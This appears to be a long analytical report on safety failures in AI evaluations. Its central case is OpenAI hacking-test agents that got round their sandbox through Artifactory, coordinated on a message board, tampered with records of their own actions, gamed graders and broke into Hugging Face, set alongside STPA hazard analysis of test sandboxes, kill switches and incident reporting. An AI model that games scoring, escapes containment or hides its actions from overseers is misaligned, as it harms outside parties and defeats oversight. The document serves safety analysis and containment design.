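|---|---|---|
| Works on it honestly | 40% | 0% |
| Stops and reports a problem | 0% | 0% |
| Tries to cheat | 5% | 5% |

Honest work is the best strategy on the solvable task, but only cheating can succeed on the impossible one. A long run strengthens the incentive to cheat because it allows more attempts. If each attempt to cheat has an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

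Agents carry habits from training into tests, even though they earn no rewards there. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training by getting round the rules, and that they probed their surroundings more as one training run went on. This behaviour might only have spoiled the test results in a sealed sandbox, but the models had a route to the internet, and another company was harmed.

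Dropping the unsolved tasks would make the test less useful, since those tasks could show that a new model is better than the last. A safer approach is to let agents give up and give them a good score when that is the right decision. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. But evaluators often don't know which tasks are broken, and a model might learn to give up on hard ones. Evaluators could include some tasks they know are impossible and others they know are solvable, and check that the model tells them apart.

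The agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer checks for this. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. If the agents had known that, they could have submitted their false answers and stopped, which would have ruined the results but avoided the intrusion.

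In July, OpenAI initially said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

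### How aviation reports near misses

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs towards another plane, which passes safely. There is no accident to investigate, but the pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. It removes names before adding a report to its database, and the aviation regulator protects people who report honest mistakes from penalties. The system has collected more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity, according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*. If pilots at one airport keep mishearing the same instruction, an analyst can spot a pattern that no single pilot could.

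*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Several events at OpenAI fit this definition:

| Event | Near miss? | Question it should have raised |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and getting online | Yes | What else can agents reach through Artifactory? |
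| June 27: responders trace an alert to the message board | Yes | Has anyone seen this before? |
| July 4–5: agents crash Artifactory, and responders find that they control it | For outsiders; for OpenAI it was already an incident | What were the agents trying to do? |
| July 8: agents get back online after the rebuild | Yes, but nobody noticed | How would we know if the fix had failed? |

The events of May 26 arguably went beyond a near miss, because agents also used strangers' exposed credentials that day to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not indicate that the team watching in May knew this.

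A national reporting system would probably have been too slow to help, because only 46 days passed between May 26 and the break-in. A shared log inside OpenAI might have been enough if someone who understood both security and model behavior had read it and been able to stop a test.

On June 27, the responders already knew about the message board and let the test continue, so information alone would not have been enough to stop it. Staff at the time needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI has since changed that default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

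### Proposals for sharing incidents between companies

Other developers could have used OpenAI's early sightings too. Anthropic, for example, began reviewing its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a system for sharing such information, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026)). Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, which is modelled on NASA's system. Members would report AI incidents and near misses confidentially, preserve the evidence and warn anyone affected, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would then look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice.

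SAFE would also set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If that deadline runs from when a company understands what happened, it would have changed little here, since OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. Near-miss reports would have mattered more, because they could have arrived weeks before the break-in.

Companies may be reluctant to file these reports. TinyFish points out that SAFE doesn't give them the legal protection that pilots have, so a company that reports a near miss could be giving evidence to a regulator or to someone who later sues it. An editor at the security training organisation SANS expects difficulty settling what counts as an AI security incident and who must be told about it. The message board in May is a hard case because no product had failed and no customer had lost data.

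Compulsory reporting may also have gaps. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, which the company never meant to release.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

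OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions, most of them about the agents' behavior. The researchers could not examine how that behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded. Accounts of the missed warnings therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to the press.

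The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because they had far too much material to read in six days. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of their analysis, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They had no access to the internal research model.

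OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that some of their judgement calls were influenced by the thought that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent, since OpenAI set the scope, could cut text and can decide whether to invite the same people again. They contrast it with the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash, which did not need Uber's permission. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Several of them embarrass OpenAI, such as the finding that the agents succeeded in tampering with some records of their own actions. The terms matter most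 for questions that OpenAI did not let outsiders investigate.

Outside investigators also depend on staff who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

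### Whether the models or the sandbox failed

OpenAI treats the models' misalignment as central to the incident. It identifies four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The best evidence of this misalignment is that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board before the attack joined in. A few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

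The case for blaming containment is also strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI's own technical report. The sandbox depended on Artifactory, a program with internet access that every agent could reach, and agents had already taken control of it once. OpenAI put a new copy in the same place and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment. It could have done so on July 5, though that would have delayed research.

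OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents got through it by using previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers therefore think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

Better instructions and controls on the models would not be enough on their own either. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models became over 100 times less likely to break into outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions from its public products. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven agents would have had much less help from one another, but a single agent found both the first credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

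An evaluator can check a sandbox before a test starts, but the test is partly meant to reveal how the model behaves. So containment has to come first, and someone has to watch for the flaws it misses. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and had found a route into the company's network. That was reason enough to stop the test, whether they blamed the models or the sandbox.

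## What a hazard analysis of an evaluation would find

In the hacking tests of 2026, evaluators learned about open connections, slow alarms and impossible tasks only after models had run into them. Engineers use hazard analysis to find such problems on paper first. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one method, STPA, in four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about.

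In an invented example, a developer hires a contractor to test whether its new model can break into a company's network. The contractor's engineer builds a sandbox of a dozen machines that belong to a made-up shipping firm. The developer has switched off the model's filters against hacking. It runs the model on its own servers, so the sandbox needs one connection to the outside. Each run lasts 24 hours, and the developer wants the results by Friday.

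### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that somebody with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Strangers on the internet have a stake in a hacking test, even if they have never heard of it. The analyst might write down:

- **L1:** People or organisations outside the test suffer harm.
- **L2:** The developer makes a bad decision about releasing the model because the test misled it.
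- **L3:** Confidential material leaks from the developer or the contractor.

The hazards are the states of the system that could lead to these losses:

- **H1:** The agent can act on systems that are not part of the test (L1, L3).
- **H2:** The agent is running, and nobody who could stop it knows what it is doing (L1, L3).
- **H3:** The test measures something other than the model's hacking ability (L2).

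The list excludes "The agent is attacking computers" because the test cannot work without that. It also excludes "The firewall has the wrong settings" because that is a cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step, since an analyst who begins with the firewall may overlook other ways for the agent to get out. They recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list should define what unsafe means.

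The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H1, the agent must not be able to act on systems outside the test. If that constraint fails and the agent can reach an outside system, someone must detect this and end the run before the agent does harm.

### Who controls what

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, with the people who have most authority at the top. Commands go down the diagram and information comes back up. For the hacking test, it looks like this:

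| Controller | What it controls | Commands it can give | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release manager | The evaluation lead | Sets the deadline and the question to answer | The final score |
| Developer's evaluation lead | The contractor's engineer and the model's connection | Approves the set-up, connects or disconnects the model | A report after each run |
| Contractor's engineer | The sandbox and the run | Sets the network rules, starts a run, asks the lead to end it | A summary of the agent's actions every 30 minutes |
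| Agent | The target machines | Sends commands to them | The machines' replies |

The diagram shows only who can give a command and what they know when they give it. The command may not be obeyed. Every controller has beliefs about the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model, and a sensible command can be dangerous if those beliefs are wrong. For example, the engineer may wrongly believe that the sandbox is sealed, or the agent may wrongly believe that every machine it finds belongs to the exercise.

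Some weaknesses are already visible at this stage. The evaluation lead can disconnect the model at once but learns nothing about the run until it ends. The engineer can see what the agent is doing but has to ask the lead to end the run. Nobody receives information about network traffic leaving the sandbox.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst now takes each command in turn and asks whether it could lead to a hazard in four ways. The controller might not give the command, might give it in the wrong circumstances, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop too soon or continue too long. These are some of the answers for the hacking test:

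| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer does not ask the lead to end the run when the agent has connected to an outside machine | H1 |
| Given | The engineer starts a run while the sandbox has an open route to the internet | H1 |
| Given | The agent sends an attack to a machine outside the test | H1 |
| Too late | The lead disconnects the model after the agent has begun to damage an outside system | H1 |
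| Continues too long | The lead leaves the model connected overnight, when nobody reads the summaries | H2 |
| Stops too soon | The lead disconnects the model before its 24 hours are up and counts the run as a failure | H3 |

The circumstances matter most in each entry. For example, starting a run is the engineer's job, and it is dangerous only when the route is open. The analyst keeps an entry even if a safeguard already exists, such as an instruction to the agent to stay inside the sandbox, because STPA considers what happens if the safeguard fails.

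The last entry conflicts with the others. A nervous lead who ends runs early protects outsiders, but may make the model look weaker than it is. The developer might then release it with too few safeguards. An analyst who listed only harm to outsiders as a loss would miss this conflict.

Leveson and Thomas write that the four kinds are provably complete. The analyst's entries may still be incomplete, because someone can consider all four kinds for every command and not think of the circumstance that matters.

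### From an unsafe action to a requirement

In the last step, the analyst asks why each unsafe action would happen. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort the explanations into four classes:

- The controller has the right information but makes the wrong decision.
- The controller's information is missing or wrong.
- The controller gives the right command, but it doesn't arrive.
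- The command arrives, but the thing it was meant to control doesn't respond.

An engineer might start a run while the sandbox has an open route to the internet. Her screen might show a green light whenever the firewall is running. The firewall is running and enforces its rules correctly, but one rule left over from a previous customer's test lets the machines download software updates, and the agent can get online through the update server. The engineer then has wrong information about whether the sandbox is closed, even though nothing has broken.

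"Check the firewall" would be a poor safety requirement, because the evaluator would just look at its green status light. A better requirement is that before every run, a program must try to reach outside addresses from each machine in the sandbox, and the run must not start unless every attempt fails, except the connection to the model. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends a similar check, in which an independent verifier judges a safeguard by separately collected evidence, such as a record of network traffic, that neither the agent nor the safeguard can alter. The connection to the model needs its own entry in the hazard analysis, since the agent might reach other systems through the developer's servers.

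Now take the lead who disconnects the model too late. The delay after the agent's first outside connection is:

delay = wait for the next summary + time to read it + time to get approval + time to disconnect

Suppose that in the worst case these take 30, 15, 60 and 5 minutes, because the lead is in a meeting. The total is 110 minutes. If the agent needs 20 minutes to do damage, the lead disconnects the model an hour and a half too late, although everyone has followed the procedure. The analyst can compare some remedies:

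| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 110 minutes |
| The engineer sees the agent's actions immediately | 80 minutes |
| The engineer can disconnect the model without approval | 50 minutes |
| Both | 20 minutes |

Even with both changes, the engineer has no time to spare. A program outside the sandbox should therefore be required to disconnect the model within one minute of any connection to an address that isn't on the approved list. People can decide afterwards whether to restart the run. A false alarm would lose the contractor one run, which is minor compared with an intrusion.

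Disconnecting the model may still not end the danger, because the agent could have left a program running on another machine. This belongs to the fourth class, in which the command arrives but the system doesn't fully respond. Lu proposes keeping a record of all the work an agent has started, delegated or scheduled, so that evaluators can cancel it too. They may have to cancel some of it before disconnecting the model, because the agent could, for example, have set up a program that starts when the agent stops sending a regular signal.

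### Why a list of failures would miss the leftover rule

Older methods of hazard analysis usually look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's parts, ask how each part could fail, and trace the effects. For the hacking test, they would ask what happens if the firewall crashes or the disk that stores the summaries fills up. These questions are useful, but they would probably not lead to the leftover rule, because the firewall is applying its rules correctly.

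Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once halted a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to pull the cars off. An engineer could have tested every part of those cars without finding a fault. Slides published by INCOSE, a society for systems engineers, similarly distinguish parts that are unreliable but harmless from parts that are reliable but unsafe. STPA also covers failures, so an analyst using it would still consider a firewall that crashes.

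### What Google's engineers found with STPA

Some of the best evidence about how much work STPA takes and what it finds comes from Google, which uses it to prevent outages in its own software. In an early pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Had Google known about them in advance, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

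*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that shows what the method looks for. Google had a program that reduced a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low, so it calculated an allowance that was too small. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could step in, but nobody had arranged for it to notify anyone. The program then made the cut, and a significant outage followed.

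Google's engineers had worked hard on how the program calculated allowances and much less on the information it received. In STPA's terms, they understood the commands better than the feedback, which Falzone and Sloss say is common. Evaluators can make the same mistake if they carefully design what an agent may do but not how they will find out what it is doing. One reason engineers look for hazards as well as failures is that a system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time, as this one did for weeks, before anything bad happens. People can use that time to correct the hazard if they know about it.

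Falzone and Sloss estimate that each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' work, and report that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way. Klein reports in *STPA for Software Systems* that Google staff have used STPA, and a related method for investigating accidents, on dozens of critical systems over five years. Thomas and colleagues describe a case in which engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to learn the method, and Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop.

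### The problem of hindsight

The invented example is not evidence that STPA works, because anyone who followed the news in 2026 would know to look for an open connection in a hacking test. Google's pilot has a similar weakness, since someone had to judge in hindsight which incidents the engineers' findings would have prevented.

A fairer trial uses systems that have had accidents the analysts don't know about. Leveson and Thomas write that researchers have run such trials, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause. They also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did, and more, at much lower cost. But Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, only references to workshop presentations.

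Google's later work is more convincing. The design in which engineers found seven flaws was already approved and ready to ship, and Thomas and colleagues believe that fixing the flaws prevented a major outage for every user in a region. They also write that engineers had several times used STPA to identify a flaw weeks before it caused a major outage, so those engineers could not have been relying on hindsight.

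It is still hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to STPA. Nobody seems to have given a second group of equally good engineers the same design and 26 hours to review it however they liked. Google's accounts also don't include a count of the scenarios that would never have caused trouble. An evaluation team short of time would want to know whether a list of 100 scenarios contains 50 serious ones or two.

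### Hazard analyses of AI systems

AI researchers have tried STPA on a few systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three that used different kinds of machine learning, including one in the Netherlands that predicted sepsis in premature babies and one that produced images from written descriptions. They found that the method needed only a few adaptations, and wrote a guideline called PHASE for people without safety training. One advantage, they argue, is that an analyst can trace a harm back to whoever can prevent it. Four people tried an early draft of the guideline, which was enough to improve its wording but not to show whether beginners find real hazards with it.

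*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* covers an AI agent that might try to steal its developer's secrets. It identifies causes that a less structured analysis might miss, such as the agent persuading the person who checks its work, or managers delaying a shutdown because they want the agent to finish.

The closest study to the hacking tests is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It compares three methods on a scenario in which AI agents write code inside the company that developed them. The methods are STPA, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is used to find gaps in plans and policies, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a danger.

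| Method | Question | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Do the published plans give every safety task to someone? | Nobody is named as having the authority to pause or restrict an agent's use |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe? | Staff might shut down an agent after it has already produced something harmful |
| FRAM | How could normal work become dangerous? | The company could switch to a stronger model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one |

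The STECA analysis identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. Using STPA, the researchers traced the late shutdown to two possible causes: a warning that was slow to arrive and an approval procedure that took too long. These are also the main delays in the invented hacking test.

FRAM revealed problems that build up without any single mistake. Even a careful reviewer may just confirm an agent's explanation of its code if she reads it before the code itself. Exceptions to the rules can also accumulate over months while staff turn off alarms that never seem to detect a problem. Each of these changes is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards.

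Carlucci and colleagues published this in June 2026. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute's agents targeted real people, using internet access that the institute had approved for weaker models. The FRAM finding about stronger models describes much the same mistake, but it is a fairly general warning, and chemical plants had been reviewing such changes for decades.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so they could not check whether any of these hazards exist in practice. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how likely or severe each would be. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it may not work for an agent that tries to evade its monitors.

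### When analysts disagree

Two analysts who study the same system will often draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as normal for such methods, which have the advantage of recording each judgement so that others can challenge it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed structure for writing scenarios, partly so that beginners don't get stuck and reviewers can spot gaps.

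An evaluation team can also make use of the disagreement. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works roughly for hazards:

estimated total = (found by the first analyst × found by the second analyst) ÷ found by both

Suppose one analyst finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. The formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so they have probably missed about five.

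The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Two people with the same training tend to notice and miss the same things, so their lists will overlap more and the formula will make the analysis look more complete than it is. If both analysts come from machine learning, both may overlook what the engineer does at three in the morning. A team would get a better estimate, and probably a better list, from two people with different backgrounds.

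Using a language model as an analyst could cause similar problems. Carlucci and colleagues used one copy of a model to propose scenarios for each unsafe action and a second copy to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe their results as candidates rather than a complete list.

### Whether these methods suit frontier AI

Engineers developed hazard analysis for machines like aircraft, where they know what each one is supposed to do and where it will operate. A general-purpose AI model has no such specification, and nobody understands in detail how it produces its answers.

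In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take this objection seriously. They have spent decades on the safety of critical systems, and they divide the traditional safety process into eight steps, from describing the surroundings in which a system will work to making the final case that it is safe. They consider hazard analysis one of the hardest and most failure-prone steps. By their account, the software mistakes that led to accidents of modern aircraft were made in deciding what to require, never in checking that the software met those requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before its two fatal crashes.

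Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most of the eight steps are difficult for a general-purpose model, but suggest some ways around this. Developers can analyse a range of representative uses in detail. They can also design for the worst credible event, as nuclear engineers do when they plan for the largest tsunami they think possible. They can add a guard, a simple and well-tested device that keeps the system within safe limits. The operators of a nuclear reactor can judge whether it is safe from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything in its core. Bloomfield and Rushby are much less impressed by developers who respond to a danger only by adjusting the model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

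These suggestions work better for an evaluation than for a released product. In the hacking test, the evaluators choose the machines, the network, the tools and the length of the run. Only the model lacks a specification, and the analyst can treat it as a controller that might send any command its connections allow. The worst credible event could be a model as skilled as the best human hackers spending 24 hours trying to escape. The guard is the program that disconnects the model when it contacts an outside address. Lu similarly argues that evaluators can block internet access without understanding how an agent plans to complete its task.

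Evaluators often switch off some safeguards for a test, so copying those of a finished product isn't enough. Lu recommends a boundary around the sandbox, with its own controls, that stays in place whatever evaluators relax inside. The article describes this design but doesn't report a trial of it.

An outer boundary is the best protection against flaws that hazard analysis can't find. In OpenAI's tests, agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about. An analyst can list "the sandbox has an unknown flaw" as a cause of H1, but she can't say what the flaw is, so she can only ask what would stop an agent that got through it.

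For a released model, the objection is much stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that anyone can list enough worst-case events to cover what AI might be used for. A good analysis of a hacking test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when millions of people have the model.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also argue for older methods, but they focus on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record depends on work that AI researchers often leave out, such as looking for hazards from the start of a project until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions for years,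 and firing birds into it is only one of the checks. AI safety cases more often rest on tests, run just before release, that find nothing wrong.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety document to confirm a decision they have already made. A table of unsafe control actions can be misused in the same way. If the contractor fills in the table on Thursday, with the sandbox built and results due on Friday, it will be under pressure to conclude that everything is fine. The contractor would do better to start the analysis before building the sandbox and reopen it whenever the developer sends a new model.

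## Whether missing expertise explains the failures

A hazard analysis could have revealed several of the problems in these cases before anyone ran a test. Training would help evaluators who skip this analysis because they have never heard of it, but not those who know it well and skip it because a manager wants results quickly.

The table lists the routine question that seems to have gone unasked in each case, and the best explanation other than missing expertise.

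| Case | Unasked question | Evidence that nobody asked it | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Human factors: how long can one person keep watching the road? | Strong: the NTSB found no safety department or safety plan | Pressure to run more cars |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Human factors: what do staff already know when the alarm sounds? | Weak: people infer it from the model's results | Epic expected hospitals to tune and test it |
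| Medical advice from chatbots | Human factors: what do patients leave out? | Weak: the trial doesn't show what the companies had tested | The products have too many uses to test them all |
| ChatGPT update of April 2025 | Human factors: what happens to people who talk to it for weeks? | Strong for the launch tests, though some staff had asked it elsewhere | OpenAI overrode its testers |
| Published safeguards | Security: what would an attacker who knows the defence try? | Strong: the inventors published their tests | Good attacks on language models were slow and expensive |
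| Irregular's hacking tests | Security: can the model reach the internet? | Fairly strong: neither company knew about the connection | A misunderstanding between the two companies |
| AISI's hacking tests | System safety: does the old risk decision suit the new model? | Strong: AISI admits that it reconsidered too slowly | Models improved quickly |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | System safety: what do the separate warnings mean together? | Fairly strong, but mostly from OpenAI's own account | Each team knew only part of what was happening |

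In most of these cases, there is good evidence that evaluators skipped a step, but not that they were unaware of it. Investigators documented a lack of safety staff only at Uber. Other researchers can at least judge the skill of the people who invented the published safeguards by reading their papers. In the other six cases, the evaluators' lack of expertise is inferred from what they missed.

Better records would help show whether missing expertise explains the failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that databases of AI incidents often lack the information people need to learn from them. It also observes that companies are more willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the agency has no regulatory power over them and is shielded from political pressure. Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares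 the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hacking incidents and acknowledges that the organisations involved wrote much of the public record. According to The Record, Irregular's August post didn't give the total number of incidents.

To find out whether safety engineers help prevent failures, researchers would need to know how often tests go well, as well as how often they fail, for teams with and without a safety engineer. Even a complete record of failures wouldn't be enough. If nine in ten evaluation teams had no safety engineer, nine in ten failures would happen to teams without one even if safety engineers made no difference.

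### From noticing a hazard to fixing it

After someone notices a hazard, the warning still has to reach a person who can act on it, and that person has to agree. Roughly:

chance of fixing a hazard = chance that someone notices it × chance that the warning reaches a person who can act × chance that this person acts

Suppose a team notices 40% of its hazards, half of its warnings reach the right person, and that person acts on half of the warnings received. The team then fixes 10% of its hazards. If training raised the share it notices to 80%, it would fix 20%. If instead every warning reached the right person and that person always acted, the team would fix 40% without any training. With both changes, it would fix 80%.

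At OpenAI, staff noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages and getting online, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about the agents' message board. Training each team in hazard analysis might have changed little, because no team had all the facts. OpenAI needed someone whose job was to gather the facts from every team. System safety engineers often do that job, but a manager without system safety training could have done it too.

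OpenAI launched the flattering ChatGPT update despite knowing about its testers' unease. Ten months earlier, at a June 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), OpenAI researcher Lama Ahmad had publicly described the general problem, the gap between how models perform in controlled safety tests and how they behave in the real world. She argued that studies of people using a model help to assess harms such as persuasion. So OpenAI employed people with relevant knowledge, but its launch tests didn't reflect that knowledge.

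### Deadlines, profit and rapid progress

Deadlines explain some of the skipped work, such as the unread transcripts from Irregular's tests. But they also make expertise more valuable, because an evaluator with two days has to know which checks matter most. At the National Academies workshop, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that people typically have to make decisions about AI risks quickly, without deep expertise in everything they are evaluating.

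The evidence for commercial pressure is better. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources. Developers wrote little about social effects, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to measure bias, so the decline probably reflects their priorities. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave low priority to disclosing matters such as costs and the origin of training data unless doing so helped a product's adoption or met a legal requirement. The study covers what developers published, though, and they may test more than they report.

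Commercial pressure can't explain every failure, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell. In AISI's case, the strongest rival explanation is that AI improved quickly. Rapid progress explains why AISI's assumptions about its agents stopped being true, but not why AISI was slow to recheck them. Change management exists because people tend to forget such checks when they replace a component, so rapid progress made the missing step more important.

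### The security specialists at Irregular and AISI

Irregular is a security firm and AISI has a security team, yet both overlooked hazards in their own tests. This is the hardest fact to explain by missing expertise.

Perhaps the evaluators had the wrong kind of expertise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that AI safety measures protect outsiders from the system, while security measures protect the system from outsiders. AISI's precautions mainly protected the institute, which makes them closer to security measures. A system safety engineer would probably have questioned this, because she starts by listing everyone who could suffer a loss.

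This argument is much less convincing for Irregular. Checking that a network is sealed is ordinary security work, and Irregular's staff must have known how to do it. A slip, or confusion about which company was responsible for the check, seems more likely than ignorance.

The argument can also be stretched to explain any failure. If a team with security specialists fails, someone can say that it needed a system safety engineer, and if a team with a system safety engineer fails, that it needed a psychologist. The claim is only worth making if a particular discipline already had a routine step for the problem, as one did for AISI's problem in change management.

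According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. The firm mentions the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of instructions about what agents must not do online. Any of these could have resulted from inexperience, haste or a considered decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had plenty of safety engineers when it designed the 737 MAX, but it still made a wrong assumption about pilots. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

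Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor fault. On the real flights, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several other warnings that the fault had set off. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

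Boeing's engineers therefore asked the right question but relied on an assumption when they could have run a more realistic trial. An AI company could hire safety engineers and make the same mistake. But one disaster doesn't show that safety engineers make little difference. Commercial flying is extremely safe, probably in part because of their work.

### What evaluators know and do

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about evaluators' knowledge. The researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, none of whom had expertise in safety engineering. They spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, STPA and the older FMEA, and then discussed with participants how they might use it.

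Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. But one product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" and dramatically change their incentives before engineers would use the methods. Others wanted to see evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

Many of the difficulties participants described in their current work were about incentives and authority. Product teams get credit for launching products, and risk assessments can delay a launch. Some companies made these assessments optional. People who found a problem didn't always have the power to get it fixed. Participants also mentioned gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing how to turn a complicated social harm into something they could measure.

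Rismani and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and the interviews are four years old and concern social harms more than accidents. Still, the interviews suggest that missing training and missing authority can both be part of the explanation, since these practitioners lacked the training and many would have struggled to use it even if they had had it.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published from 2018 to December 2023 and found that few studied people using the system. An earlier count by Google DeepMind (2023) found that 85.6% of evaluations tested what the model could do, 9.1% studied how people interacted with it and 5.3% looked at its wider effects on society. The shares depend on the cut-off date and the definitions. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms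 in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that tests of longer conversations were rare, and that most were designed around a hostile user rather than an ordinary one.

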